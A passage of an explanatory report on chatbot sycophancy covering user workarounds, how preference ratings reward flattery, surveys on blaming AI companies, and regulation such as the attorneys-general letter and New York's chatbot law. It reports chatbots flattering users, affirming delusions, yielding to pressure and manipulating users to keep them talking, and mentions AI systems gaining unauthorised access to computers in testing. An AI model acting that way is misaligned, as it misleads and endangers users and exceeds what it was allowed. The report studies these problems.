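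Disclosure is a more natural remedy for people who suspect a motive, but simple labels and warnings did not clearly reduce a chatbot's influence in the experiments described earlier. According to the University of Florida, Sun and Wang want chatbots to signal when they adapt a particular reply to the user, and want users to be able to adjust how much this happens. Such a signal would at least help users who accept that chatbots flatter people but doubt that it is happening now. Sun and Wang's experiment did not test the idea, and developers have little commercial reason to interrupt agreement that users enjoy.

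### Workarounds and settings

Users can already ask ChatGPT for less flattery, most obviously through custom instructions, which are standing notes about how the chatbot should behave. OpenAI recommended these after the April update. It reasoned that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of personalities, which it introduced later that year.

Instructions can greatly reduce sycophancy. Lee describes a test in which de la Rosa and Madisetti of Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight AI models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. Having the model also check its own reply increased the reduction to 77%. The accuracy-first instructions in Naveed and Fain's tests also worked well, though the chatbot still ended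 up with a wrong answer about 18% of the time.

However, researchers wrote these instructions to address a particular failure. The student in Bo and colleagues' study who asked ChatGPT for honesty instead of validation saw no improvement. Asking for honesty doesn't specify what honesty requires, while Naveed and Fain's instructions specify that a user who repeats a claim more forcefully has not offered new evidence. Most people would not think to write that unless they had already seen a chatbot change its answer under pressure.

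Instructions also seem to work less well on praise. Naveed and Fain asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user, and had GPT-4o judge which feedback was more positive. When the user claimed to really like the work, the unmodified version gave more positive feedback than it did without the remark in 95% of comparisons. The accuracy-first version still did so in 65%, where about 50% would mean the remark made no difference.

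The same test supports a second workaround, asking neutral questions. The unmodified version's feedback became more positive in 80% of comparisons when users said they had written the work, and in 46%, close to no effect, when they said they had not. A poet who wants an honest opinion would therefore do better to present the poem as someone else's, or at least not mention who wrote it. Lee suggests listing the options without revealing a favourite, and asking for the strongest objection first. This advice is sensible, but similar training by Koyuturk and colleagues did not significantly improve people's final decisions.

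Leaving an opinion out of the question may not be enough if it is stored in the chatbot's memory. OpenAI has seen cases where ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. Users can avoid this by using temporary chats with personalisation switched off. The presenter Mikah Sargent did so when he tested GPT-6 for sycophancy in November 2026, TWiT.tv reports, and this excluded both his saved memories and his custom instructions. Users whose custom instructions ask for criticism would therefore have to type that request again.

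Users can also switch to another chatbot, as some on Reddit considered after comparing ChatGPT with its rivals. Switching may reduce the flattery but is unlikely to end it, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no model free of it.

All these methods depend on the user noticing the problem and wanting it solved. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles is enough, because so many of their participants chose the sycophantic chatbot. The worry is fair, but participants exchanged only three rounds of messages with each of the three chatbots and did not know how they differed, so their choices show which conversation they enjoyed. Fewer people might choose the sycophantic style if the settings menu said that it agrees with users even when they are wrong.

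### What ratings leave out

The GPT-4o update shows how ratings can mislead. The people who liked the model in the small trial may have been careful and typical users, but they could rate only what they noticed, and it is easier to notice that a reply is pleasant than that it leaves out an objection.

Factual errors can be just as hard to see. PRISM participants compared replies from AI models and chose the one they preferred. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of these conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases the user chose the reply with the most mistakes. These users may have wanted the truth, but training a model on their choices would reward errors.

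Some harms also appear outside the conversation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Users are unlikely to take this difference into account when rating a chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic model made people more willing to use it again but less willing to repair a quarrel.

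Even a user who objects to the flattery can give a high rating because they enjoy it, and the rating would record only the enjoyment. The headline of Caddy (2026) quotes a user with this mixed reaction: *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*.

Lee argues that users bear half the responsibility for agreeable AI, because their likes and return visits taught the models to behave this way. This overstates users' responsibility, since someone who presses thumbs-up is reacting to one answer and has no say in how the company will use the reaction. OpenAI acknowledged that interpreting users' feedback correctly was ultimately its own responsibility.

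Surveys have the opposite weakness, because people can ask for truthfulness without having to hear an unwelcome truth. A better measure of demand would keep tone constant and make people choose between accuracy and comfort on a task where they later learn the right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three chatbots the same instructions on tone, and a majority of participants still preferred the sycophantic one, so tone alone does not explain its appeal. But 45.4% preferred a chatbot that was neutral or challenged them, and making the majority's choice the default would give these participants the chatbot they had rejected.

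## Does blaming company incentives lead to pressure for regulation?

A company that sets its chatbot's default behavior by what is popular with users has little commercial reason to reduce flattery, so people who object may turn to the government. Users might decide that chatbots flatter them because flattery is profitable, then blame the company, and then support rules to restrain it. This would explain actual laws only if officials were responding to those users.

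For AI in general, researchers have tested parts of the link between blaming company incentives and pressure for regulation, but none of the studies here asked the same people both why chatbots flatter and whether they want regulation. Officials have begun to act against sycophancy, mostly citing deaths and harm to children.

### Doubts about motives and ability

Many Reddit users thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable for business reasons, but their comments don't show how common that belief is among the public. Some large surveys come closer to showing what the public thinks, because they separate trust in AI's abilities from trust in its safety and ethics. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. On average, 65% had faith in AI's technical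 ability, such as giving accurate output, while 52% thought it safe and ethical, for example in being fair and protecting privacy. The gap appeared in countries with very different levels of trust. In Finland, half thought AI systems provide a helpful service and a third thought them safe and secure, compared with 83% and 72% in Egypt.

People therefore seem to doubt AI's values more than its competence, but the second category doesn't measure only moral trust. It also covers security, which may be poor because a system's makers lack skill. The questions were also about AI systems in general, and the survey ended before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 drew attention to sycophancy.

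Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a more direct question about motives. A 2023 survey asked 1,099 American adults whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits. With "no" scored as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, the average was 3.19, so people leaned towards no. They had similar doubts about competence. The published averages imply a score of about 3.4 for whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. (The paper's table gives 4.84 for this question, but that figure duplicates the entry for a question about governments and does not fit the average for the whole scale.)

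### Blame that misses the company

When an AI system causes obvious damage, most people blame the company. In 2026, YouGov asked Britons about AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal testing. A majority (56%) said the company that built and deployed the system was most responsible, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers. Most respondents supported legal liability for companies (64%) and stricter government regulation of testing (61%). Only 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry.

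The companies presumably did not want their systems to break into anyone's computers. People can evidently blame a company and want it regulated without thinking it intended the harm, although some respondents may have suspected the companies of cutting corners to save money.

People can also blame parties other than the company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three. Some of the AI's share moved to the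 victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

In those cases the user and the victim were different people. Someone who acts on a chatbot's flattery is usually both, so any blame not placed on the company would probably fall on them. Some students in Bo and colleagues' experiment blamed themselves.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) suggests another reason why flattery might not lead people to blame developers. In its experiments on harmful decisions by algorithms, blame of developers depended largely on whether the decision seemed unfair, while blame of users depended more on how harmful it seemed. A compliment rarely seems unfair to its recipient, who may need to see a commercial motive or a bad result before blaming the developer. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged by discrimination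 when an algorithm was involved, and they warn that this could weaken collective action against discrimination.

### From blame to support for rules

*Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* (2026) is the closest study of whether blame leads to demand for regulation. It surveyed 705 people online about harms such as discrimination by companies' AI systems, and measured whether they thought the company had acted intentionally, was accountable and had been negligent. These judgments were linked to anger and empathy, which in turn predicted both forgiveness of the company and demand for regulation. People could want to forgive the company and regulate AI at the same time, so support for regulation is not a reliable sign that someone suspects bad motives. The survey also did not vary what people believed about the company, so those who already favoured regulation may have been more inclined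 to think the company acted intentionally.

Bullock and colleagues' survey shows how strongly trust in companies is linked to support for two policies, slowing AI development and banning advanced AI such as systems smarter than humans. The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower support was for each standard deviation of trust or perceived risk. Each policy has two columns, one for the analysis of trust without perceived risk and one for the analysis that added it.

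| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with risk added | Bans | Bans, with risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

People who distrusted AI companies were more likely to support slowing AI, as the chain predicts. But the link was only about half as strong once the analysis included perceived risk, and for bans it disappeared. Distrust may still matter indirectly, if people who think companies put profit first conclude that AI is dangerous. The scale for trust in companies also combines the questions about profit and control, so it cannot show whether doubts about values or about competence matter more. And a person may want to stop AI from becoming smarter than humans without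 caring whether chatbots are sycophantic.

People who think a company is exploiting its users may still oppose regulation if they don't trust the government to do any better. Their view of existing rules also matters. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of attitudes towards EU rules, found that whether people thought current regulation adequate was among the best predictors of whether they wanted legal requirements. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70% thought AI regulation necessary and only 43% thought current laws adequate, so many people want rules for reasons unrelated to flattery. But 71% also expected government and industry to regulate AI together, which they probably wouldn't want if they didn't trust companies at all. Support has remained broad since then. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026), a survey of more than 1,600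 Americans, reports overwhelming support for AI regulation, regardless of party.

An experiment could show whether blame causes support for rules, by giving people different accounts of a company's motives and then asking about policy. The nearest experiments gave people information about other effects of AI:

- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans.
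- Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that reading a story about automation did not make Americans more supportive of government intervention.
- Heinrich and Witko, whose 2024 study Bullock and colleagues cite, found that describing AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

Information about AI can therefore change support for regulation, but learning about a possible harm does not always do so. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* is more relevant because some participants received warnings about the harms of sycophancy, but it did not measure their views on regulation.

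### Accident and manipulation in one letter

The official document that deals most directly with sycophancy is a letter of 9 December 2025 from 42 attorneys general of US states and territories (2025). It demanded changes from thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI. Attorneys general are their states' chief legal officers and can sue companies that break consumer-protection law. The letter concerns "sycophantic and delusional outputs". "Delusional" here means false or likely to mislead the user, and includes replies that make the chatbot seem human.

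The letter gives two accounts of sycophancy. The first treats it as a product defect and is close to the technical explanation. The letter says that giving human feedback too much influence in training can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer", and it cites OpenAI's post about the GPT-4o update. The second account treats sycophancy as a failure of values. The letter calls sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users, and its examples include manipulating users to increase retention.

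The two accounts are compatible, since a company may produce a flattering model by accident, discover that customers like it, and leave it unchanged. The attorneys general come close to this argument when they warn in their letter that companies could be liable for failing to fix a model after release. But they offer no evidence there that any particular company kept a model sycophantic for profit.

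The attorneys general do not need to settle the question of motive, because they rely on several kinds of law. They cite duties to warn users of risks and to avoid selling defective products, which suit an accidental fault. They also cite bans on unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, which suit an accusation of manipulation. Their sixteen demands are similarly mixed:

- To deal with a defective product, they want safety tests before release, permanent warnings on the screen, and a recall if a company cannot stop dangerous outputs.
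- To deal with bad incentives, they want companies to separate decisions about safety from efforts to increase revenue, and to judge leaders on safety instead of just growth.
- To check on the companies, they want independent audits, and researchers who can test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval.

The permanent warnings would resemble the banners in the labelling experiment, which did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence. The attorneys general also want companies to categorise complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics, which could help researchers more than users. If the categories recorded what people thought had gone wrong, the statistics could begin to show how common each explanation is.

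The letter contains little about public opinion. The attorneys general mention complaints to their offices about chatbots' conversations with children and a survey in which 72% of parents were concerned about AI's impact on their children. They cite no evidence of how users explain flattery.

The letter asked companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026, but it has no legal force of its own. It was also part of a dispute over who should regulate AI. *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two weeks earlier, 36 attorneys general had cited sycophantic outputs in opposing a federal ban on state AI rules.

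### What the chatbot laws restrict

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, often personal conversations with users. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), Tobey, Carr and Atleson report that the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force and that the other nine would take effect in 2027. The laws mostly require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, protect minors, respond to crises and avoid posing as licensed professionals. A chatbot could meet all of these requirements and still flatter its users, for example by praising every business plan they describe.

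California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would think it human, and to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Neither rule protects users from flattery if they already know that ChatGPT is a machine. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed further child-protection bills, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A session limit fits a concern about excessive use, which is closer to the business theory of flattery, but it doesn't change what the chatbot says.

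New York has gone furthest. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that Governor Hochul signed S9051B in October 2026. The law bans twelve categories of chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027 and requires providers to check users' ages. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) lists "flattery or sycophancy" as one of the twelve.

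The original New York State Senate bill prohibited outputs that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety. The law firm Fox Rothschild says the version both houses passed prohibits outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", and its summary doesn't mention safety. If courts read the law that way, New York will not have to show that a compliment was dangerous or that the company wanted it. But someone will have to distinguish encouragement from flattery, and the two experienced teachers in Vennemeyer and colleagues' study often disagreed about the difference.

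The argument for the New York law does refer to motives. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) describes a memo in which the bill's sponsor warns of chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave and use guilt to keep them talking. The accusation is that chatbots manipulate users to prolong use, but it concerns guilt, and flattery may be on the list because it seems to be a similar tactic. Brinsa adds that the law can reach general-purpose assistants and that users will get the children's version until they prove they are adults. Adults who enjoy praise may therefore notice the law mainly as an age check.

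The EU's approach depends more on whether an AI manipulates people. Bullock and colleagues list manipulative AI among the practices that the EU's AI Act bans. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary flattery that arose by accident in training. A regulator would have a stronger case if a company knew that flattery was harming people and kept it to hold their attention.

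### Deaths and children

The reports of deaths are a simpler explanation for these measures than public resentment of flattery. The attorneys general begin their case with a list of tragedies, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. One of the court cases they cite dates from 2024, before the GPT-4o update. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's press release, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), describes the deaths, the danger to children and the need for safeguards, but does not contain the word "sycophancy".

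The lawsuits follow the same pattern. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January, a month after the letter, for allegedly preying on children and leading them to self-harm. It was the first such case by a state. The later *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) says that the complaint objects to the app's human-like design and mentions other state and federal inquiries. Google and Character.AI settled other suits that January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Meta and Character.AI have also barred minors from their chatbots, which need not make the chatbots any less flattering to adults.

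Campaigners also expect concern about children to persuade people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) tested messages about AI on groups of conservative and liberal Americans. The argument for safety rules that worked with all the groups opened with concerns about jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. This list did not include flattery, though "dehumanisation" could cover some of the same worries.

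Concern about children can include concern about manipulation. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a list of state bills compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen, distinguishes between bills that protect minors from "manipulative features" and bills that protect them from "extreme harms". In 2025, California enacted SB 243, which the list places under extreme harms, while Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which it places under manipulative features. These outcomes are weak evidence that laws against manipulation are harder to pass, since Arizona's bill against extreme harms was also vetoed in 2026, and New York has since prohibited chatbots from flattering minors. Politicians may also restrict their bills to children because limits on what chatbots can say to adults would face more opposition.

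The deaths do not explain everything in the attorneys general's letter. Its account of how training produces sycophancy is based partly on OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, which followed users' complaints. The complaints therefore contributed indirectly to the letter, but this depended on users noticing the behaviour, whatever they thought had caused it.

Pressure for regulation may also lead people to blame company incentives. Someone who had never wondered why chatbots flatter people could read in the news that 42 attorneys general call it a dark pattern, and conclude that companies do it for profit. If a survey later found that people who hold this belief also support regulation, the belief could be an effect of the officials' campaign rather than its cause.
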